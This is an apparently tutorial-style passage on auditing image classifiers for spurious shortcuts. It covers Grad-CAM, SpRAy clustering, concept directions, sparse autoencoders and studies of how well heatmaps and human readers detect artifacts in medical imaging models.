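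Grad-CAM, introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), stops at a late layer instead of going back to the pixels. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. Each filter *k* in a layer produces a grid of activations *A*ₖ(*p*), where *p* is a position in the grid. Grad-CAM calculates a weight for each filter and adds up the weighted grids:

*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σₚ ∂*f*/∂*A*ₖ(*p*)

heat(*p*) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*p*))

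*Z* is the number of positions, so *w*ₖ is the average gradient for the filter. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. In many networks the last grid has only 7 × 7 cells for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. A small text label beside a lesion may fall in the same bright area as the lesion.

The maximum in the formula also removes negative evidence. In a Grad-CAM map for "not smiling", the bold watermark on the unsmiling face would probably be missing, so auditors should make a map for each label. Averaging the gradients can also highlight places that did not contribute to the score. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by multiplying gradients and activations position by position.

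### Choosing a method

| Method | Needs from the model | Cost per image | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Gradients | One backward pass | Pixel |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | One run per patch | Patch |
| Shapley values | Outputs only | 2^*d* runs, or fewer with sampling | Feature or region |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Usually 20–300 backward passes | Pixel |
| LRP | All layers and a rule for each | About one backward pass | Pixel |
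| Grad-CAM | A convolutional layer and its gradients | One backward pass | Grid cell |

For a neural network that classifies images, it is reasonable to start with either Integrated Gradients with two baselines or LRP, and then occlude the regions they highlight. Samek and Müller suggest that ordinary users may prefer coarse, smoothed maps, while developers need full resolution and negative evidence. Auditors need both of these too, so Grad-CAM's coarse maps are rarely enough on their own.

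None of these methods shows a tint clearly, because a tint changes every pixel slightly. Attributions for a regular pattern, such as a scanner's stripes or an electrical hum in a recording, also spread over the map. Auditors can make such a pattern visible by calculating attributions for frequencies instead of pixels or moments in time. For a model that scores the similarity of two images, they may instead need attributions for pairs of features, one from each image.

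Different methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Before drawing conclusions from a disagreement, auditors should check that both methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same features and use the same baseline. They should also repeat the calculation with more steps or samples. In the example, occlusion gives the marker 3 and Integrated Gradients gives it 2, although both calculations are correct.

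Attributions may seem misplaced because of a problem with the attribution method or with the model. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, distinguished these cases by altering the input where the attribution was high and checking whether the prediction changed.

### Where, but not what

A model may be relying on a shortcut even when its heatmap is bright only on a skin lesion, because it may be using the lesion's colour, which may come partly from the camera. If a pixel's red value is *s* + *t*, where *s* comes from the skin and *t* from the camera's tint, a pixel attribution gives one score to the sum and cannot divide that score between *s* and *t*. Delzer and Bender note that this makes it hard to judge features that overlap in the image, such as background texture and a colour cast.

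Their watermark experiment has the same limitation. Every photograph had a watermark, and the useful clue was its boldness. A heatmap can show that the watermark matters, but a reader who didn't know how they made the data might assume that the clue was the watermark's presence.

The signs and colour channels of attributions can help narrow down which feature a model uses. Sundararajan and colleagues computed attributions for a network that grades diabetic eye disease and found that they were positive around the edges of lesions and negative inside them. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. Looking at the red, green and blue attributions separately before adding them up can also help, since a camera's tint might affect one channel more than the others.

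The problem is smaller in text, where locating a word also identifies it without a further test. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they require, they found that the model treated "charles" as evidence for a yes-or-no question. It remains unclear why the model learned this.

### Reading the heatmaps

A few clean heatmaps do not clear a model, since the images may not contain the spurious feature. Auditors should therefore sample from separate groups:

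- Confident correct predictions for each label, because a shortcut usually gives the right answer on the collected data.
- Confident wrong predictions for each label, because these are likely to include images in which the spurious feature and the label disagree.
- Both kinds from each site or machine, because an artifact may occur at only one of them.

"Confident" predictions could be the quarter with the highest scores for the predicted label. Images should be chosen at random within each group, since people tend to pick striking ones.

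The number of heatmaps auditors need to read depends on how rare a shortcut they want to find. If a shortcut affects a share *p* of the images in a group, the chance that *n* random images all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To keep this chance below 5%, they need 29 heatmaps for a shortcut that affects 10% of the group and 59 for one that affects 5%. Splitting the images by two labels, three sites and whether the prediction was correct gives 12 groups, so reading 29 heatmaps from each means reading 348 in total. If a group of confident errors has fewer than 29 images, auditors should read the heatmaps for all of them.

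Two people should read the heatmaps independently, one who knows the subject and one who knows how the data were collected. A radiographer, for example, may recognise a scanner's mark that a doctor has learned to ignore. Singh and colleagues warn that experts may favour explanations that match their expectations over those that reflect the model's behaviour. Both readers should therefore record what they see before they judge whether it makes sense.

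Someone other than the readers should remove the label, prediction and site name from the files, then shuffle the files. All heatmaps should use the same colour scale, because software that rescales each image separately can make a negligible attribution look strong. A few decoy heatmaps from a network with random weights show how often the readers see a meaningful pattern where there is none.

For each image, the readers note where the strongest attributions are, choosing from fixed categories such as "lesion", "surrounding skin", "border", "text" and "spread over the whole image". In a second column, they write down every property of that region the model could be using, such as colour, outline or sharpness. They then mark each property as valid, invalid or undecided according to the list they made before the audit.

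The auditors restore the hidden information only after both readers have finished, then count the entries by label, site and correctness. If "border" appears in 20 of 29 confident positive predictions from one hospital and in 1 of 29 from another, they have reason to suspect a shortcut and should test for it. A shortcut that affects only 1% of a group is harder to find this way, because the auditors would need 299 heatmaps from that group to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

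## Sorting many explanations to find unknown shortcuts

Even an auditor who reads enough heatmaps to come across a rare shortcut may not recognise it. Most auditors would dismiss a single heatmap with a bright strip along one edge as noise. If thirty heatmaps out of 3,000 have the same strip, an auditor who sees them days apart may never connect them.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a shortcut that the researchers missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand. They had trained a neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object, and checked heatmaps for all 20. The network needed square images, so software padded the photographs at the edges. On aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a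 sign of an aeroplane. The researchers noticed this only after using software to sort the heatmaps into groups. When they padded the images differently, the network's output changed considerably.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

The sorting method they used is called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It works as follows:

1. Choose one class and compute a heatmap of that class's score for each of its images. (With several classes at once, the groups may simply reproduce the classes.)
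2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same coarse grid, so that small shifts in position matter less.
3. Measure the distance between every pair of heatmaps. For 1,000 heatmaps, this means 499,500 distances, which is little work for a computer.
4. Cluster the heatmaps, so that those with small distances between them end up in the same group.
5. Inspect a few images and heatmaps from each cluster, starting with clusters that are small or far from the rest.

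A common choice for step 3 is the cosine distance,

*d*(*r*, *r*′) = 1 − (*r* · *r*′) / (|*r*| |*r*′|),

where *r* and *r*′ are the lists of scores in two heatmaps. It is 0 if the heatmaps have the same pattern, even if one is stronger overall, and 1 if they highlight entirely different places.

"Spectral" refers to the clustering in step 4. The software connects each heatmap to its most similar neighbours and computes the matrix *L* = *D* − *W*, where *W* contains the similarities between connected heatmaps and *D* is a diagonal matrix of each heatmap's total similarity to its neighbours. If the heatmaps form *k* groups with no connections between groups, exactly *k* eigenvalues of *L* are zero. Real groups usually have a few connections between them, so these eigenvalues are small but not all zero, and a jump after the *k*-th one suggests there are *k* groups. The eigenvalues for the aeroplane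 heatmaps had large gaps, which indicated that the network was using several distinct strategies.

The horse classifier from the first section, which relied on a watermark, came from the same study. It was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model, trained on the same photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a previously unnoticed source tag, usually in the lower left corner. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag, the model no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

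SpRAy found four groups among the horse heatmaps. One highlighted the horse and its rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other things typical of riding. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape photographs. The model's output was "horse" in all four groups, so comparing outputs would not have separated them.

It is better to inspect the images in a cluster than to use the cluster itself as a label. Delzer and Bender, for instance, got poor group labels when they used SpRAy to decide which images contained the spurious feature.

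### Grouping explanations inside the network

SpRAy split the source tag into two groups even though the shortcut was the same, presumably because the tag was in a different place in the two formats. To see why position matters, suppose the coarse grid has only four cells. A heatmap that is bright on a ruler in the lower left is (0, 0, 1, 0), and one that is bright on a ruler in the upper right is (0, 1, 0, 0). Their cosine distance is 1, as large as the distance between a ruler and a lesion in different cells, so we can't tell from these numbers that both images contain a ruler.

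Auditors can avoid this by clustering latent relevance, the scores that LRP assigns to the network's internal units as it works back to the pixels. In a convolutional network, the same filter responds to tick marks wherever they are in the image, so taking each filter's highest relevance over all positions discards the marks' location. If one filter responds to tick marks and another to the edge of a lesion, the two ruler images might have latent relevances of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.2), which are less than 0.001 apart in cosine distance.

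In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) compared the two versions on a network that classifies skin lesions. Clustering the pixel heatmaps for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, left the images with rulers scattered, while clustering the latent relevances from a late layer grouped them together. Images with the black circle that a microscope leaves around a lesion formed a group in both versions, as one would expect, since the circle is always in about the same place.

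Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) also use latent relevance, but they describe everything the network does for a class instead of singling out unusual cases. The software fits a Gaussian mixture model, which represents the data as overlapping clouds of points. The centre of each cloud is a prototype, a typical pattern of relevance over the units. For each prototype, auditors can see the images closest to it, the units with the highest relevance, and the share of the class it covers.

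Auditors can also cluster the units themselves. The latent relevances form a table with one row for each image and one column for each unit. Comparing rows groups the images, as before, while comparing columns groups units that contribute to the same predictions. A few units far from all the others may respond to an artifact. Auditors find out what a unit responds to by looking at the images in which its activation or relevance is highest.

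DORA (Data-agnostic Representation Analysis) compares units by what activates them. For each unit, it generates images that activate the unit strongly and records how the other units respond. It treats units with similar responses as close. On the skin images, DORA singled out units for rulers and for white hair, while the comparison by relevance singled out units for rulers and for a bluish tint. Pahde and colleagues classify the tint as an artifact, but a bluish area can also be a real sign of melanoma, so a dermatologist would need to look at these images.

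People usually inspect the results of all these methods on a two-dimensional map that places similar items near each other. Such maps distort larger distances, so auditors should check any apparent outlier against the original distances.

### Retrieving more affected images

A cluster may contain only some of the images with a ruler. To find the rest, auditors can use the first ones to estimate a concept direction *h*, a list of weights for the units in one layer. The score of any image *x* is then

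*s* = *h*ᵀ*a*(*x*),

where *a*(*x*) is the list of the units' activations for that image. The formula multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products.

Suppose a layer has three units. The first responds to thin dark lines, the second to evenly spaced tick marks and the third to hair. If the direction for "ruler present" is *h* = (0.5, 1, −0.5), an image with activations (4, 3, 0) has a score of 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 3 − 0.5 × 0 = 5.

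| Image | Lines | Tick marks | Hair | Score *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Ruler partly covered by hair | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Bare skin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hair without a ruler | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Both images with rulers are at the top. The unit for lines could not have separated them from the hair, since its activation is 4 for both the uncovered ruler and the hair alone. The direction separates them by subtracting the activation of the hair unit.

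There are two common ways to calculate *h*. One is to train a linear classifier to separate activations with the artifact from activations without it, and use the classifier's weights as *h*. The other is to subtract the average activation without the artifact from the average with it. Pahde and colleagues prefer the classifier for retrieving images because it better predicts whether the artifact is present. For correcting a model, they prefer the difference of averages because it more accurately describes how the artifact changes the activations.

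The auditors then rank all the images by *s* and inspect the top ones that nobody has labelled as affected. They correct the labels, recalculate *h* and repeat this until they find no new cases. They can also use latent relevances for one class instead of activations, which helps if an object is spurious for one label and valid for another. A pacemaker, for example, would be a valid reason to predict "implanted device".

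To test the ranking, Pahde and colleagues used images in which they knew where the artifacts were. They measured average precision, which one calculates by going down the ranking, noting the share of affected images so far each time another one appears, and averaging these shares. A perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results for one middle-to-late layer of a VGG16, a convolutional network, compared with the best single unit in that layer:

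| Artifact | Concept direction | Best single unit |
|---|---|---|
| Plaster on the skin | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Ruler | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Pacemaker | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Increased brightness | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Timestamp | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Microscope circle | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The choice of layer makes a large difference. In an early layer, the average precision for pacemakers was 0.16. In the last convolutional layer, the direction for timestamps had an AUC of 0.98 but an average precision of 0.43, while a single unit reached 0.83. The AUC can be this high even if many of the top images are clean, because far more clean images rank lower. Average precision is therefore more useful to auditors who read from the top.

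The ranking also revealed mistakes in the existing labels. Pahde and colleagues looked at some images with very high scores that annotators had not marked as containing a ruler, a pacemaker or ink, and found the artifact in them. In one, the ink was barely visible.

Auditors can run LRP from *s* instead of from the class score to see what a direction responds to. For the microscope circle, the heatmaps highlighted only the inner edge and not the whole black area, so the networks had learned a narrower feature than the one a person would describe.

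### Which methods found which artifacts

Pahde and colleagues tested the methods on four public datasets: the ISIC 2019 skin images, 10,662 endoscopy images of the digestive tract, 28,878 chest X-rays and 21,837 electrocardiograms (ECGs). The three image datasets already contained artifacts. They also inserted one artifact per dataset into a single class, so they would know exactly which examples had it. They put a black microscope circle on 20% of the melanomas and a timestamp on 10% of the endoscopy images with disease. They brightened 10% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart. In the ECGs, they replaced the first second of one lead with a constant high value in half the cases of left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber.

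The networks learned to use the inserted artifacts. When the researchers added them to all the test images, the accuracy of a ResNet50, another convolutional network, fell from 87% to 28% on skin images, from 97% to 60% on endoscopy images and from 81% to 42% on chest X-rays. On the ECGs, overall accuracy hardly changed, but the network wrongly predicted hypertrophy in 43% of the cases without it, up from almost none.

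The table summarises what the researchers found with convolutional networks. A dash means that they report no result for that combination.

| Artifact | Origin | Clustering images by latent relevance | Clustering units | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler (skin) | Real | Separate group | Outliers | – |
| Plaster (skin) | Real | Separate group | Outliers | – |
| Reflection (skin) | Real | Separate group | Outliers | – |
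| Skin marker (skin) | Real | Separate group | – | – |
| Microscope circle (skin) | Inserted | Separate group | Outliers | Own prototype |
| Insertion tube (endoscopy) | Real | Group, but no outlier | Group, but no outlier | Own prototype |
| Timestamp (endoscopy) | Inserted | Separate group | Group of similar units | Own prototype |
| Pacemaker (chest) | Real | Separate group | Outliers | No clear prototype |
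| Brightness (chest) | Inserted | Separate group | Not recognisable | Own prototype |
| Constant signal (ECG) | Inserted | Group, but no outlier | Outliers, less clearly in the main text | Own prototype |

The brightness shift shows why looking at both images and units is useful. The brightened X-rays formed a clear group, and PCX gave them a prototype. But no unit stood out, and the example images for the relevant units did not make their shared brightness obvious. A ruler that appears in several images is easy to spot, but slight excess brightness is hard to recognise without normal images for comparison.

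The ECG result shows that a search for outliers can miss a common shortcut. Half of the hypertrophy cases contained the constant signal, so using it was normal behaviour for the network. PCX still found it, as a prototype that covered 50% of the class. The problem would be worse in the pen-mark example from the first section, where 90% of the diseased images have ink and the outliers would be the diseased images without it. Auditors should therefore inspect the largest clusters as well as the unusual ones. An outlier may also be a valid but rare reason for the prediction rather than a shortcut.

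PCX missed one important shortcut. Pahde and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches, on the endoscopy images with timestamps. Its accuracy dropped from 93% to 42% when they put the timestamp on every test image. None of its PCX prototypes focused mainly on the timestamp. Clinically meaningful features dominated them, so someone who had read only the prototypes would probably have approved the model.

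Pahde and colleagues conclude that all the artifacts were detectable with the right method. But they knew what they were looking for. Their experiments show that the artifacts are visible in the results, but not how often an auditor without this knowledge would notice them, or how much time that auditor would spend on harmless clusters. Encouragingly, the search for the inserted microscope circles also turned up an unexpected second group with a different kind of black circle.

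### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering the units works poorly if a single unit responds to several unrelated things, such as rulers and blood vessels. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network that rewrites the activations *z* of the first as a much longer list of features *c*, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from these features:

*c* = TopK(*Wz* + *b*), *ẑ* = *Vc*

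TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *V* so that the reconstruction *ẑ* is close to *z*. Each column of *V* is a direction in the original activations, so the autoencoder produces thousands of candidate concept directions without labels, though someone still has to work out what they mean.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the activations of two image models, BiomedParse (medical) and DINOv3 (general-purpose), for 909,873 slices from CT and MRI scans. Using only ten of the BiomedParse features, they retained 87.8% of the AUC on tasks such as recognising which organs are present. The AUC was about 0.80, compared with 0.907 for the original activations. The percentage makes this result look better than it is, because random guessing,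 with an AUC of 0.5, would retain 55%.

The researchers used MedGemma, a language model that accepts images, to describe the 100 most coherent features of each autoencoder from example images and scan information. In a separate run, MedGemma received the images again and picked the right description out of five for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected by chance. The descriptions included the type of scan, the imaging plane, anatomy and patient demographics. Several of these could be spurious features in a diagnostic model, but Wesp and colleagues did not test for shortcuts.

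This is a fairly easy test, because the wrong descriptions came from other features at random and may have named a different organ or type of scan. No clinician checked the descriptions, and the scans showed only normal anatomy. The study also has a useful warning for anyone who judges an autoencoder by its reconstructions. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a network with random weights, the best one reproduced 91.5% of the variance in the activations. But the features from this network were of little use, with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.65. (Other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to tissue slides, which a later section covers.)

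### Asking a language model which features are spurious

With thousands of features, even reading the descriptions takes a long time. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had a language model pick out the suspicious features. They trained a pneumothorax classifier on 1,152 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a chest drain, and the other half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly.

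The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the activations of a chest X-ray model. They kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with and without a pneumothorax. For each feature, they gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five training X-rays with the highest activation, with the active areas highlighted. They asked it to describe the highlighted structure and rate the feature from 0 to 10. They did not give it drain labels or any information about how the feature related to the diagnosis.

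They compared two sets of instructions for rating features. The first included the fact that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a drain, and features were rated partly on how specifically they marked a tube or line. 24 features scored at least 8 and counted as drains or tubes. The second set didn't mention drains, and features were rated only on whether the highlighted structure was something other than evidence of a pneumothorax. 38 features scored at least 8, including features for ECG leads, text and image borders as well as tubes. An auditor who doesn't yet know the shortcut could use only the second set.

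Fel and colleagues checked the ratings in two indirect ways. They first used the selected features to sort X-rays by whether they showed strong or weak signs of the suspected shortcut, and calculated a small set of directions from the differences between the two groups. They then compared these directions with one based on real drain labels. The overlap was about 0.98 for both sets of instructions, where 1 would mean that the set completely contained the drain direction. Eight random directions in a space of this size would give about 0.1, so the selected features clearly captured the drain.

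The second check trained the classifier with a penalty for relying on these directions. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training on data in which drains and pneumothorax were independent gave 56.0%. Several variants with the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%. However, each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so an accuracy of 56% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, which is too wide to conclude that the penalty works better than balanced data.

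The experiment also relied on human labels. The researchers calculated the directions from 600 X-rays that they had balanced using drain labels, and they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires such labels too. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut wouldn't have these labels. Both checks test the selected features as a group, so they don't show whether a radiologist would agree with the rating of any particular feature.

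The individual ratings depend on the instructions. Of the 24 features that the first version identified as tubes, only 18 also passed under the second, and the other 6 scored below 8 for spuriousness. The example images are another source of error, because a feature may respond to a drain in its five strongest images and to ribs in hundreds of weaker ones.

The features themselves may also be unstable. Training starts from random weights and rewards only a good reconstruction from few features, which many different sets of features may achieve about equally well. Results also varied with the settings in the study by Wesp and colleagues, where a coherence score for the best DINOv3 features ranged from 0.36 to 0.71 depending on the number of features and how many could be active at once. They did not test whether the same features reappear when training is repeated, and Fel and colleagues describe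 only one autoencoder for the X-rays.

Auditors can test whether a feature is stable by training several autoencoders from different random weights. If a "drain" feature is stable, each autoencoder should have a feature with nearly the same direction and mostly the same top images. A feature that appears only once may still point to a real shortcut, so it is better to test it by altering the images than to discard it. Finding no suspicious feature in a single autoencoder is weak evidence that the model has no shortcut.

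## Checking a suspicion: missed shortcuts, false alarms and intervention tests

A cluster of heatmaps that are all bright in one corner gives auditors reason to suspect a shortcut, but they can be wrong. Explanations can also miss a shortcut that the model does use. To measure how often each error occurs, researchers build models with known shortcuts.

### Models with known shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used X-rays of children's hands in five age categories, X-rays of knees with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added one of three artifacts to the training images of a single class, such as the hands of children before puberty, and trained a network on the altered dataset. The artifacts were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and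 a slight blur of the background, which was harder to see than the other two.

They then checked whether the network had learned to rely on the artifact. They took images that lacked the artifact and that the network did not assign to that class, added the artifact, and calculated the share that the network now assigned to the class. They called a network "spurious" if this share was above 0.85, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three artifacts.

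The researchers tested three families of explanation on these networks:

- Attributions, namely the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The last of these computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero in each layer on the way back.
- Concept activation, using a method called TCAV. Someone chooses a concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", and collects example images (325 per concept here). The software estimates a concept direction from them and measures how much the class score rises when the activations move in that direction.
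- Training-point ranking, which orders the training images by how much the loss on a test image would change if the network had trained without them. If the top images for a tagged hand all have tags too, the tag may be a shortcut.

They made three comparisons:

| Measure | What it compares | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | The spurious network's explanation of an image with the artifact, and an ideal one that highlights only the artifact | People who look at the right images can see the shortcut |
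| Cause for concern | The spurious and the normal network's explanations of an image without the artifact | People who have only such images would notice nothing |
| False alarm | The spurious and the normal network's explanations of an image with the artifact | A clean network looks as if it relies on the artifact |

For heatmaps, the measure of similarity is the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. Adebayo and colleagues read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

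| Method | Artifact | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Tag | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | Tag | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | Tag | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Tag | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Input gradient | Blur | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | Blur | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | Blur | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
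| Guided Backpropagation | Blur | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image, with similar results for the stripes. None reliably highlighted the blurred background, although the networks depended on it just as heavily.

The false alarms are more worrying. When the researchers showed tagged images to normal networks, which ignore the tag, the heatmaps still resembled the ideal map that highlights only the tag. The similarity ranged from 0.46 to 0.61 on the hands and from 0.73 to 0.81 on the dogs. With the input gradient on dogs, the similarity was slightly higher for the normal networks (0.76) than for the spurious ones (0.71).

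The "cause for concern" figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of untagged images give no sign of the shortcut. But for three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' heatmaps was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. Any two networks that start from different random weights may differ about as much, but checking this would require the same figure for two normal networks. In practice, an auditor has no second network for comparison.

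TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them. It gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only concepts a radiologist would list, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks. A variant that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

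Training-point ranking also worked only for people who already suspected the artifact, because they had to start from a test image that contained it. It could even create false confidence, because a common measure of such rankings improved when the network relied on the artifact. That measure counts how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image.

### What people concluded from the explanations

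In the same study, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious features and told the others nothing. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
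|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV leaned towards rejecting the spurious model. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV still rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. But the lower rating was a 3, the middle of the scale, and a model rated 3 might well go into use.

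Adebayo and colleagues conclude that auditors who want to confirm a visible shortcut with a heatmap should use images that contain the suspected feature and explain the score of the class associated with that feature. A heatmap for a different class, or for an image without the feature, may show nothing.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to these measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They computed the measures for two kinds of invented heatmap, one highlighting exactly the right feature and the other pure noise. The ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 for known-signal detection and 0.991 for cause for concern, while the noise scored 0.965 and 0.996. The measures therefore hardly distinguished a perfect explanation from a worthless one, at least on the simple drawn shapes in this test.

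Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to predict from a single explanation which kind of network it came from, using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The classifier's test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 50% is chance level and would mean that the classifier could not use the explanations to tell the two kinds of network apart.

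The experiments used two collections of computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The artifacts were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe and random noise over the whole image.

| Explanation | Images | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | dSprites | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| Influential training images | dSprites | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Concept extraction | dSprites | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |
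| Integrated Gradients | 3dshapes | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Influential training images | 3dshapes | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Concept extraction | 3dshapes | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

Most surprisingly, the classifier identified the spurious networks on 3dshapes with at least 98% accuracy even from images that did not contain the artifact or belong to the class associated with it. The researchers could see nothing unusual in the heatmaps. On dSprites, accuracy was only 59% to 69%.

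This is compatible with what Adebayo and colleagues found, because a heatmap can contain information that people can't see. Suppose a shortcut shifts the attribution of every pixel by a tenth of its usual standard deviation. Nobody would notice this in any one pixel, but if the image has 4,096 pixels that vary independently, a classifier can add them up in a way that shifts the total by 0.1 × √4096 = 6.4 standard deviations, and it will almost never be wrong. People look for bright patches and can't do this sum by eye. Neighbouring pixels in a real heatmap are not independent, so the classifier would gain less from adding them up.

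The classifier was also trained on information that an auditor lacks, namely explanations from 140 networks, each labelled as relying on this particular artifact or not. To train such a classifier, auditors would have to build networks with the artifact, so they would already need to suspect it. The artifact was unknown in the sense that the classifier was given no description of it, but the training labels depended on it. Auditors who do suspect a particular artifact can paste it into some test images, which takes far less work than training 200 networks.

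### Sanity checks and localisation scores

Some general tests of heatmap quality don't require a known shortcut. The randomisation test replaces some or all of a network's trained weights with random ones and recomputes the heatmaps. If they barely change, they can't depend much on what the network learned. Some methods fail this test. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a model for editing chest X-rays, cites studies in which heatmaps stayed nearly identical after randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues say the same of methods that keep only positive values in the backward pass, such as Guided Backpropagation. This may be why Guided Backpropagation did best at finding the tag but worst on false alarms, since it probably traces any sharp edge.

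Passing the randomisation test is not enough, though. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at a second American hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Both models' Grad-CAM heatmaps passed. After the last layer was randomised, their average rank correlation with the original heatmaps was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer.

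The researchers then examined the findings that the models reported, of which 47% to 66% were false, depending on the model and the site. They measured how strongly each finding's heatmap was concentrated on the chest. At the training hospital, this measure separated true from false findings about as well as guessing, with an AUC of 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer. The models' own confidence reached 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the heatmap measure to a detector that used only the model's outputs never raised the AUC by more than 0.011. In Hanoi, the convolutional network's heatmaps contained some information, with an AUC of 0.62, but the relationship was the reverse of the one at the training hospital, so a detector calibrated before the move to Hanoi became worse.

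This means that a heatmap in a medically sensible place is no reason to trust a prediction. Chapagai and colleagues' explanation is that a confident false finding rests on strong evidence of some kind, and that evidence is usually in the chest too. The result doesn't directly test shortcut detection, because a false finding need not come from a shortcut.

Another common test is the pointing game, which counts how often a heatmap's brightest pixel lies inside the region an expert marked. In the same study, Grad-CAM's brightest pixel fell inside the region for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. Radiologists who marked one point placed it inside the region for 88.8% of findings.

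Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, point out that the pointing game assumes a well-trained model uses the object itself. Auditors can't assume this, because it is what they want to find out. If a model recognises horses by a source tag, an accurate heatmap highlights the tag and scores badly, while a method that always highlights the middle of the picture may score well. The same reservation applies to newer benchmarks that use localisation as one of their measures, such as *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional networks and vision transformers.

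### Clinicians as readers

Expertise doesn't seem to protect doctors from a wrong model, even though they know far more about X-rays than the participants in the dog-breed study. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians about visual, written and combined explanations. Across all three types, 50% of the participants trusted false diagnoses. Chapagai and colleagues also cite a randomised study in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

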